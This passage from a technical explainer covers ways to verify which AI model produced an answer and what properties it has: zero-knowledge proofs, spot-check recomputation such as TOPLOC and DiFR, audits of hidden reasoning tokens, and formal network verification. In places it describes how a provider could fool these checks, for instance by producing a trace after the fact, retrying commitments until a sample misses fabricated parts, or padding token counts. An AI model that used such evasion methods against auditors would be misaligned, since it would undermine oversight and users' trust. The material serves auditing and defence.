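| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 400 billion | 32.5 billion |
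| Proving time | 388 s per inference | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 18.8 MB per request | 134.8 MiB |
| Verification time | 2.4 s | 17 s on 24 CPU threads | 19 s on one CPU core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

These figures come from different hardware and from proofs of different statements. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one generated token, the one that follows the text in the window. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers measured no difference in speed. A Sable proof covers every generated token and where the model stopped.

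Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so it suits auditors of open models. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve prevents this leak with a hiding commitment, but the commitment can serve only 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, the provider must repeat a preparation step, which takes about 39 minutes, after about 16 million requests.

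An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Anthropic's figure in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve needs about nine seconds. A start-up called Attestable claims at least 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. The company labels these results alpha, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, and had not published its code when Infobae reported on it.

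At 15 minutes per proof, an audit of 1,000 prompts takes 250 hours, or more than ten days, if the proofs run one after another. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens take about 2.6 hours. Sable would take about 26 hours for 1,000 requests of 4,096 tokens, which would cost $64 by Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents each.

The auditor's workload has grown, however. A thousand zkLLM proofs would take up about 183 megabytes, while a thousand FlashProve proofs would take up almost 19 gigabytes. Checking the FlashProve proofs one at a time would take 4.7 hours. But a single CPU thread can check a proof in about 21 seconds, so an auditor with 24 threads could check 24 at once and finish in about 15 minutes, if the checks didn't slow each other down.

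### Proofs of scores, training and fairness

Most research so far concerns single outputs, but the insurer's second stage needs a proof about a test score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes a general way to produce one. The provider proves its model's output on every item of a dataset and combines the proofs into a record of the score, while the weights stay private. The researchers demonstrated this on several types of model, including image networks and small transformers, the type used in language models. They also propose letting users challenge the provider to prove that a later answer came from the same weights. This would take less computation than proving every answer, since the provider would need a proof only when someone asks.

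*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a similar proof, for models with up to 13 billion parameters, that a committed model reaches a claimed training objective on inputs chosen by an auditor. Xia and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for the largest model on a 512-token input. This is the sum of separate benchmarks on synthetic data, so a complete audit could take longer.

ZkAudit extends the method to training data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to prove facts about a model's training and its data while keeping both secret. ZkAudit supports an image classifier and a recommendation model, and can be used to check for censorship and copyrighted material. With a tool like this, the insurer might prove that no medical records went into training, but only if it can define a medical record precisely enough for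 a program to recognise one. For example, a rule that looks for diagnosis codes would miss a doctor's letter pasted into a notes field.

Proving the training itself is still slow. Xia and colleagues cite a system for proving the fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It takes about two to four minutes to prove each training step, roughly a thousand times as long as running the step. At two minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about two weeks.

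Luck and colleagues review nine certification papers, of which three prove group fairness and one proves individual fairness. Group fairness compares outcomes between groups, while individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions. The insurer would have to choose a fairness measure before proving anything. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates for, say, tenants and homeowners. Equalised odds requires equal approval rates among valid claims and, separately, among invalid ones. If tenants make more invalid claims, a model could satisfy equalised odds but not demographic parity.

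Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system that checks both measures in public. Participants post encrypted records on a shared board, each with a zero-knowledge proof that the record is well formed. The system works with more than 1,000 participants and reveals neither the model nor its data.

The same paper proposes ZKMLOps, a framework for using zero-knowledge proofs at four stages of a model's life. The insurer could use it as follows:

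- Data and preprocessing: prove that it removed postcodes from every training record.
- Training and offline metrics: prove that training on those records produced the committed weights, and that the model passed its accuracy test.
- Inference: prove that the committed model denied a particular claim.
- Online metrics: prove that the model's accuracy on this month's claims is still above 92%.

An engineer chooses a proof system for each stage. One criterion is whether the system needs a secret for setup, since anyone who kept that secret might be able to forge proofs. Another is resistance to quantum computers, which matters if a customer may dispute a denial many years later. In tests with two existing proof toolkits, the framework's management software added a small, stable delay. The tests show that the software works with both toolkits, but it doesn't reduce the computation the proofs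 require.

### Who can afford it

Help Net Security reported that FlashProve's overhead per GPU was about 72 times compared with ordinary serving software, rising to about 94 times under the heaviest load. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software takes to run the same model, and about 90 times as long as a faster standard system.

Part of the reason is that AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on one GPU only because the prover processes the layers one at a time.

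Faster hardware should help, though perhaps less than its designers expect, because speeding up one operation often makes another the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 accelerators for zero-knowledge proofs and found that only three had been evaluated on machine learning, all with image networks.

The insurer could probably prove every decision with current methods. If it decides 1,000 claims a day and each file fits into 1,024 tokens, one GPU running at FlashProve's speed could prove a day's decisions in under three hours. A hosted provider that proved every answer would need dozens of times as many GPUs as it has now. Scaramuzza and colleagues say that full zero-knowledge auditing is best suited to audits on demand, where an auditor asks for proofs of selected results. Other approaches reduce the work by checking only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), for example,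 checks a sample of the model's layers.

### Proving an integer version of the model

Even a perfect proof applies only to the fixed-point version of a model. Solberg measured how much accuracy the conversion costs for Qwen2.5-32B:

| | Original, 16-bit | Standard 8-bit version | Sable's integer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
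| Same most likely next token as the original | – | 95.5% | 86.3% |

The benchmark scores fall only slightly, but the most likely next token differs at about one position in seven. Storing some intermediate values at 12 bits instead of 8 would close 37% of the gap in how well the model predicts text, but Sable can't yet prove that version.

FlashProve has the same difficulty. Solberg reports that its integer model and the 16-bit original disagree about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout if disagreements were independent. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest provider that runs the ordinary model therefore can't simply add such proofs to its answers afterwards.

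Solberg proposes serving the integer model itself, so that the proof covers exactly what the customer receives. FlashProve also offers a looser check that accepts some deviation from the most likely tokens, but Ticong points out that passing this check doesn't establish how the provider generated the text. Solberg's approach is better for the insurer, which should convert the model first, have the auditor examine the integer version, and then use that version to decide claims. The test score would then reflect any accuracy lost in the conversion.

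Most chat services draw tokens at random, but FlashProve requires deterministic answers. Sable can prove a randomly sampled answer if the random numbers come from a seed that depends partly on a number the customer supplies. This prevents the provider from trying many seeds and choosing the answer it prefers.

### When the statement is wrong

A proof system can work correctly and still prove a wrong result if its equations are careless. In a field with p = 17, the numbers 3 and 20 are equal, so such equations could accept a total of 20 when the correct total is 3. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and sums inside a large model can approach that size. Solberg therefore adds limits to every equation to keep both sides below p. The lookup tables have a similar weakness, because the basic lookup argument is unsound when there are more than p lookups. A 4,096-token proof needs about 108 billion,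 so Sable splits them into 103 groups.

Such mistakes are easy to miss because honest proofs still pass. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove the three properties for their protocol. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and people still have to read the Lean statements to judge whether they express the intended properties.

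A correct statement may also be narrower than a customer assumes. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short, because the result is a valid shorter reply. Ticong adds that the customer must get the model's commitment from a trusted source. If the insurer sent a commitment with each letter, it could commit to a different model every time and still prove every decision correctly. The auditor's signed certificate prevents this in the three-stage workflow.

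According to Infobae, FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

### False inputs

The proof for the burst-pipe claim takes the file x as given. If the insurer adds a false fraud score to the file, the model may deny the claim and the proof will still be valid. A proof about a test score would likewise be valid even if the answer key repeated past adjusters' mistakes, and false group labels would let the insurer prove that an unfair model is fair.

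Scaramuzza and colleagues respond by binding proofs to approved data as well as to an approved model. For example, an independent surveyor could sign the photographs of the burst pipe, and the insurer could prove that the model received the signed files unaltered. The insurer could then no longer change the evidence, but the customer would still depend on the surveyor to record the damage honestly. In this framework, the auditor receives the proofs as evidence and still has to decide whether the insurer complies with the rules.

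## Spot checks by repeating the computation

The most direct way to check whether a model produced an answer is to run the model again. This needs no trusted chip or cryptographic proof, but the verifier must have the model's weights. The provider records a small trace of the computation behind each answer, and the verifier later reruns a random sample and compares the results with the traces. The insurer's regulator, for example, could hold the claims model in confidence and recompute about ten of each day's 1,000 decisions.

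Checking a language model's answer takes less computing than writing it, because the provider generates one token at a time while the verifier can process the finished answer in a single pass. *DiFR* reports that checking is three to five times as fast as generation in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model partly on computers its developers did not control, says it can be up to 100 times as fast.

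### Why exact comparison fails

Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101. The 16-bit format bf16, which many language models use, keeps fewer than three decimal digits, and each layer of a model adds up thousands of products.

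The order of the additions depends on the type and number of GPUs, the software, and the batch (the group of requests the server processes together). Servers have several small programs, called kernels, for the same calculation, and often choose between them by batch size. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's argument that hosted models give varying answers mainly because the load, and so the batch size, changes. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how much other people are using the service.

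The numerical differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

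Test scores vary too, especially on short tests. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the standard deviation of a model's accuracy in bf16 reached 12.6 percentage points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, it was about 2 points or less. A verifier that required identical numbers would therefore reject many honest providers.

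### How TOPLOC allows for rounding

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Rounding differences make an ordinary hash useless here, so TOPLOC uses an encoding in which similar activations stay comparable. The method has four steps.

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the activations from the model's last hidden layer and keeps the 128 largest, with their positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this layer has 4,096 activations per token.
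2. The provider finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, and stores its coefficients.
3. The verifier runs the claimed model on the prompt and answer, finds its own 128 largest activations, and evaluates the stored polynomial at their positions.
4. The verifier compares the polynomial's values with its own activations and accepts if the differences are small enough.

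A simplified example with two activations shows why the polynomial works. If the largest values are 7 at position 2 and 1 at position 5, the line y = 11 − 2x passes through both, and the provider stores 11 and −2. A verifier running the same model evaluates the line at positions 2 and 5 and gets 7 and 1. With a different model, the largest activations might be at positions 3 and 8, where the line gives 5 and −5, which are unrelated to that model's activations. The real scheme uses whole numbers and remainders to avoid further rounding.

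The encoding takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. Storing the whole layer for every token would take about 1,000 times as much.

The largest activations are the best to compare because rounding disturbs small values more. A computer stores a number much as scientific notation does, with an exponent for its scale and a mantissa for its digits. Ong and colleagues compared exponents at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. The exponents matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% of activations in the whole layer.

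For bf16, the verifier accepts at most 38 mismatched exponents out of 128. Where the exponents match, the mantissas may differ by at most 10 units on average, with a median of at most 8. The honest and dishonest cases in the experiments were far apart:

| What differed between provider and verifier | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention layers | At most 28 |
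| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC also detected every provider that used bf16 when the verifier expected 32-bit numbers, this time through the mantissas. Recording the trace for a 13-billion-parameter model added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and validation took 81 milliseconds. Ong and colleagues report no false accusations and no missed substitutions, but they chose the thresholds after studying these errors, so accuracy may be lower on new models and traffic.

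Smaller changes are harder to detect. The researchers found only a narrow margin between bf16 and 8-bit inference, and they expect light fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be hard to detect too. *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold fails to detect quantisation, although a classifier trained on the same data can.

A provider can also cheat while producing a genuine trace. It uses a cheaper model to write the answer, then runs the claimed model once over the finished text to produce the trace. This saves money because the single pass costs less than generating the text with the claimed model. TOPLOC shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

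### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

To check the choice of words, the verifier needs the random numbers the provider used for sampling. Software usually generates these from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed, the provider and verifier get the same random numbers, so an honest provider has little freedom in what it answers.

*DiFR* applies this to a common sampling method that adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the candidates for the next word are "covered", with a score of 5.0, and "excluded", with 4.8. At a temperature of 1, the noise generated from the seed adds 0.3 to the first and 1.0 to the second, so "excluded" is picked, with a total of 5.8 against 5.3. The verifier's GPU might compute scores of 5.01 and 4.79, which lead to the same choice. If the provider's answer said "covered" instead, the verifier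 would record a gap of 0.48 between its own totals for the two words. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with what honest services produce.

More than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs, which made a 4-bit version of the model easy to detect. The AUC, measured at false-alarm rates of up to 1%, exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. Compressing the model's stored results for earlier tokens to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method also detected simulated faults in the sampling software, which is useful because a compiler fault affected Claude in 2025.

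Results were weaker when the honest examples came from several types of GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the simple average could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in that case, though it could when the provider and verifier used matching hardware. One software package ran the right weights but differed from the others about as much as a service with 8-bit compression did. The researchers left it out of their main set of honest examples and say that users must decide whether to accept such a difference. A list of authorised configurations would settle in advance which differences are acceptable.

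The provider has to disclose how it samples and let customers set the seed. At temperature zero the check needs no seed, so anyone with an open model's weights can run it today. But a provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

The same paper presents Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed activations and needs no shared seed. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and used 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it can't show who chose the words, so the researchers recommend using both of their methods when the stakes are high.

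### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Providers could instead remove the numerical differences by making the service batch-invariant, so that a request gets exactly the same output whatever else is in the batch. The usual method is to fix one kernel for each operation, which can slow the server. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer. Throughput fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

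Xin and colleagues keep many of the fast kernels and fix only the values that let the batch affect which kernel is used. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, while the deterministic modes in two popular serving packages took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. With fixed seeds, models with up to 70 billion parameters gave bit-for-bit identical answers in different batches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead, and *CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable answers by padding batches to a constant shape.

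Where this works, the verifier can go back to exact comparison, and a single wrong token shows a deviation. But Detent's guarantee holds only for one deployment, so the verifier has to use the same GPUs, software version and settings. ReproFuse, the system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), produces identical results on different GPU architectures by using only standardised arithmetic operations. Until most providers adopt something similar, verifiers will still need tests that allow for rounding differences.

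### How many answers to check

If the verifier checks each answer with probability q, and the provider has substituted k answers, the chance of checking at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 1% and k = 300, the chance of checking at least one substituted answer is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of answers. A provider that substitutes 300 answers in a million faces the same risk as one that substitutes 300 in a thousand, although the verifier has to check more answers in the first case. If the insurer sent one claim in five to a cheaper model, it would substitute 200 answers a day. The regulator would then have an 87% chance of checking at least one of them on the first day and a 98% chance by the end of the second.

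The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the answers to be checked are chosen at random, outside the provider's control. *INTELLECT-2* relies on this to keep contributors honest, since they can't tell which batches the developers will check and they lose a reward if a batch is bad.

The provider must also commit to all its answers and traces, for example by publishing a Merkle root, before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could wait for the sample and then run the claimed model on just those prompts. *Seal, Then Sample* describes a subtler danger when software derives the sample from the provider's own commitment. A provider could fabricate part of the computation, commit, see which parts the sample covers, and try again until the sample misses the fabricated part.

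That system also samples within answers, where the odds of detection are lower. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it checks three of the computation's 161 parts at random, so if one part is false, it has a 1.9% chance of checking that part. The chance of detection would reach 95% only after a provider had falsified one part in each of about 160 separately sampled answers.

The calculation also assumes a reliable test for each answer. If the test catches only half of the substituted answers checked, the chance of catching at least one of the 300 falls to 78%. False alarms may be a bigger problem. A 1% check of a million answers covers 10,000, of which about three would be substitutes. A test that wrongly fails 1% of honest answers would add about 100 false alarms, making the few substitutes hard to identify.

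Comparing tokens works especially poorly for short answers because subtle changes take thousands of tokens to detect. The verifier can combine many answers to reach that number, but the result applies only to the group as a whole, and a few substitutes in a large group may go unnoticed. Comparing activations works better. The insurer's model is even easier to check, since the regulator can compare two scores directly and allow for rounding in the last digits.

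A provider may dispute a failed check. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate error limit for each operation in the network, then narrows the dispute to a single operation that a referee can rerun with little compute.

Spot checks protect the customer with the burst pipe mainly by deterring the insurer, because at a rate of 1% there is a 99% chance that nobody reran the model on that customer's claim.

### Counting tokens that the customer can't see

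A bill for a language model contains a claim about quantity, such as "this answer used 3,000 tokens", and most of those tokens may be hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), customers can't see reasoning tokens through the API but pay for them as output. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, cite a benchmark run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772.

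CoIn lets an auditor check the token count without reading the reasoning. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and computes an embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) for each token and block. It hashes these into a Merkle tree and gives the auditor the root. When a customer questions a bill, the auditor asks for a few randomly chosen embeddings and the neighbouring hashes, and checks that they hash to the same root.

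This catches a provider that bills for 4,000 tokens after committing to 3,000, but the provider could also include 1,000 junk tokens in the commitment. CoIn therefore uses two small classifiers to judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. Sun and colleagues report detection rates of up to 94.7%, but the rate was 40.1% when the provider had forged only 10% of the tokens, so modest padding would often go undetected.

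The auditor also depends on the provider for the embeddings. *Token Inflation* (2026) concludes that no audit of this kind can guarantee an accurate count while the provider controls the evidence, and that the count has to come from trusted execution. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes signed receipts that link each charge to a particular call and add less than a tenth of a second per request. The guarantee holds only if the signed evidence is true.

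An auditor with access to the model can do better. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that reliably detects, after about 70 queries, providers that misreport how many tokens the model used for a given text. If the auditor could also see the hidden reasoning and knew the seed, rerunning the model should expose padding too, because the claimed model would not have generated the junk tokens.

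### Who can use spot checks

Recomputation is cheap, but more people need the weights than with hardware attestation or zero-knowledge proofs:

| | Recomputation | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hold the weights | The provider and the verifier | The provider | The provider |
| What the customer trusts | The verifier, its copy of the model and the random draw | The chip manufacturer, the attested code and the machine's physical security | The cryptography and the equations |
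| What each answer costs | About 8 bytes per token for TOPLOC's trace, plus one pass for each answer checked | Less than 7% extra for most queries on Hopper GPUs | About 72 times ordinary serving per GPU for FlashProve |

If checking an answer costs a third as much as generating it, checking 1% of answers adds about 0.3% to the provider's computing bill. Unless the arithmetic is repeatable, each check gives only statistical evidence that the answer was computed as claimed, whereas a proof establishes this conclusively for every answer that comes with one.

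The method therefore works best for open models, because any customer with enough hardware can be the verifier. It also works for a private model if the provider gives a copy to someone it trusts, as the insurer might with its regulator. A developer can use it to look for faults on its own servers. A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights, so it can't check the provider's trace.

Some designs let the customer of a closed model check samples of the computation without receiving the weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer picks blocks of the model and a TEE recomputes them. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary user, and the provider returns a commitment to its token scores with each answer. The auditor then reveals its identity and demands a proof for that answer. The provider can't distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones beforehand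 or change its scores afterwards, but the scheme still requires the provider's agreement.

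## Mathematical proof of how a network behaves

Even if the insurer runs the examined model and reports the examination honestly, its 1,000 test claims cover only 1,000 inputs. Formal verification can show that a network's outputs have a certain property for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has submitted. This makes it the strictest way to support the third premise, that the examination measured the property the provider claims. A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, shows that a provider ran a particular computation correctly.

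### What a verifier proves

A specification defines a region of inputs and states what must be true of the output for every input in that region. For the burst-pipe claim, which the model scored at 0.62, the region could contain every version of the file in which the repair estimate differs by up to 5% and the reporting delay by up to one day, with all other entries unchanged. The required output is a score above 0.5. If the model meets this specification, no error within those limits could have caused the denial. If it doesn't, there is a counterexample, perhaps a file with a repair estimate 3% lower that the model would approve.

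A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a property that fails somewhere in the input region being checked. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Unsoundness is the more serious flaw, because an unsound verifier may certify a dangerous network, while an incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown".

People still have to choose properties that matter. The University of York guidance gives the example of a self-driving car, where robustness to changes in image contrast matters less than robustness to changes in the weather.

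### A proof for two neurons

Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network has one input d, between 0.1 and 0.5, and computes

y = ReLU(d) + ReLU(0.5 − d)

The specification is that y is at least 0.4. The simplest method bounds each term separately. The first term lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second between 0 and 0.4, so y lies between 0.1 and 0.9. This range is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because y could be 0.1 only if d were 0.1 in the first term and 0.5 in the second.

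A better method keeps both terms as expressions in d. Neither d nor 0.5 − d is negative in this region, so each ReLU returns its input. Then y = d + (0.5 − d) = 0.5, which proves the property.

If d could go down to −0.1, the first ReLU would return d for some inputs and 0 for others. But ReLU(d) is never less than d, so y is still at least d + (0.5 − d) = 0.5. Linear bound propagation applies this idea to a whole network. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the resulting expressions through to the output.

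When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can divide the region and bound each piece separately. With the simplest method, a piece of width w gives a lower bound of 0.5 − w. Two pieces of width 0.2 give 0.3, which is not enough to prove the property, but four pieces of width 0.1 give 0.4, which is. The number of pieces, and so the amount of computation, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input into four parts produces 1,024 pieces for five inputs and more than 10^18 for 30.

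The verifier can also split on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to its ReLU as separate cases. Splitting on n undecided neurons can produce up to 2^n cases, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on earlier methods. Branch-and-bound verifiers compute bounds first and split only where the bounds are inconclusive.

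### From collision avoidance to today's verifiers

The best-known early success was *Reluplex* (2017), which verified properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that Reluplex solves the linear parts of the problem first and deals with ReLUs only when it has to, so it can often ignore many of them.

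In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the aircraft and five outputs, one per advisory. Four properties are checked on every network and six more on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification took between seconds and days per problem, and some runs never finished. In July 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winning tool took about two seconds on many of them.

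That tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. By 2024, its team leader, Huan Zhang, had led four consecutive winning teams, according to Wyllie (2024) in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

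| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
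| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These are α,β-CROWN's results. Parameter count alone doesn't determine difficulty. The vision transformers are tiny compared with VGGNet16, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear function, and the organisers of that set removed the easy problems. The regions are often very small. For the transformers, each colour value could change by 1/255, or one step of brightness. Another set allowed a camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

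Training a network to be easier to verify usually reduces its accuracy. One image classifier in the competition was right on 83.5% of test images, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% as correct and robust to changes of 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of 8/255, was right on 57.2% and certifiably robust on 35.5%.

Newer specifications can compare two runs of a network. The insurer might want to prove that reporting a leak sooner never raises the denial score, all else being equal. The competition's specification language couldn't express this kind of property, called monotonicity, until the 2026 version. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity problems based on ACAS Xu, so a network can satisfy its original safety properties and still violate a simple rule of this kind.

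### When the verifier is wrong

The York guidance calls the product of formal verification "irrefutable evidence", which is fair if the proof is correct, but the software that searches for proofs has bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, one established tool, NeuralSAT, received 94 penalties for results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN received one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second and received none.

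Some verifier mistakes may go unnoticed. A tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN proved. ACT received ten penalties on other problem sets, but a false proof would be hard to detect on this one because its organisers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to output proofs that other software can check. The insurer's regulator would then not have to trust the verifier.

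Rounding can also make a proof wrong about the deployed network, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. In the two-neuron example, the exact value of y is 0.5, but a computer might return 0.4999999. A proof that y is at least 0.5 would not hold for that computed value, but a proof that y is at least 0.4 leaves room for the error.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it can handle networks too large for exact methods. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common answer.

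Let p be the probability that f answers "deny" on a noisy copy, and suppose that p is above one half. Write p = Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Moving x by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the probability of "deny" falls to Φ(a − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σa. The answer from g is therefore the same everywhere within the certified radius

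R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it. Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies of a claim get the answer "deny". If p were below 0.9931, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time, since 0.9931^1000 is just under 0.001. Using 0.9931 for p gives R = 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. If the tester ran 100,000 copies and all got the same answer, R would increase only to about 0.95.

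An exact verifier's proof, if correct, holds with certainty, whereas there is up to a 0.1% chance that the smoothing certificate rests on a misleading sample and p is really lower. On average, up to ten of every 10,000 certificates the insurer issued this way could be unfounded. But each valid certificate covers every input within the radius, even one an adversary chose, which a statistical bound from ordinary testing does not.

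The certificate also applies to g rather than f, so the insurer would have to run its model many times for each real decision. The method suits images and measurements better than text, because adding 0.25 to a word has no obvious meaning.

### Proofs from a network's internals

The proofs so far cover small regions, but the insurer's claim is about overall accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on accuracy across all possible inputs for a very simple task. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations.

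The researchers looked for shorter proofs using mechanistic interpretability, which means working out which algorithm a network's weights implement. These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

One proof splits the model into its main parts and checks them separately, so it can skip most combinations of inputs. It takes about 2^25 operations, or four million times fewer than running the model on every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that relies more heavily on the discovered algorithm takes about 2^21 operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

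The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights that look like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst way these could combine, even if they nearly cancel out in practice. One short proof that treated them crudely guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues consider this problem the key obstacle, and it appears even in a one-layer model.

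*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points to two follow-up studies and recommends such proofs for judging explanations of networks, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with a larger model, GPT-2, and tries to certify that its next token stays the same under small changes to the input's internal representation. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at a radius of 0.002, but sampling showed that some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and sampling found no false certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is encouraging, but it isn't a strict proof because the safety factor was chosen by sampling.

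### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to provide guarantees of safety. The argument has five premises:

1. Critical infrastructure and other safety-critical systems have to meet high safety standards.
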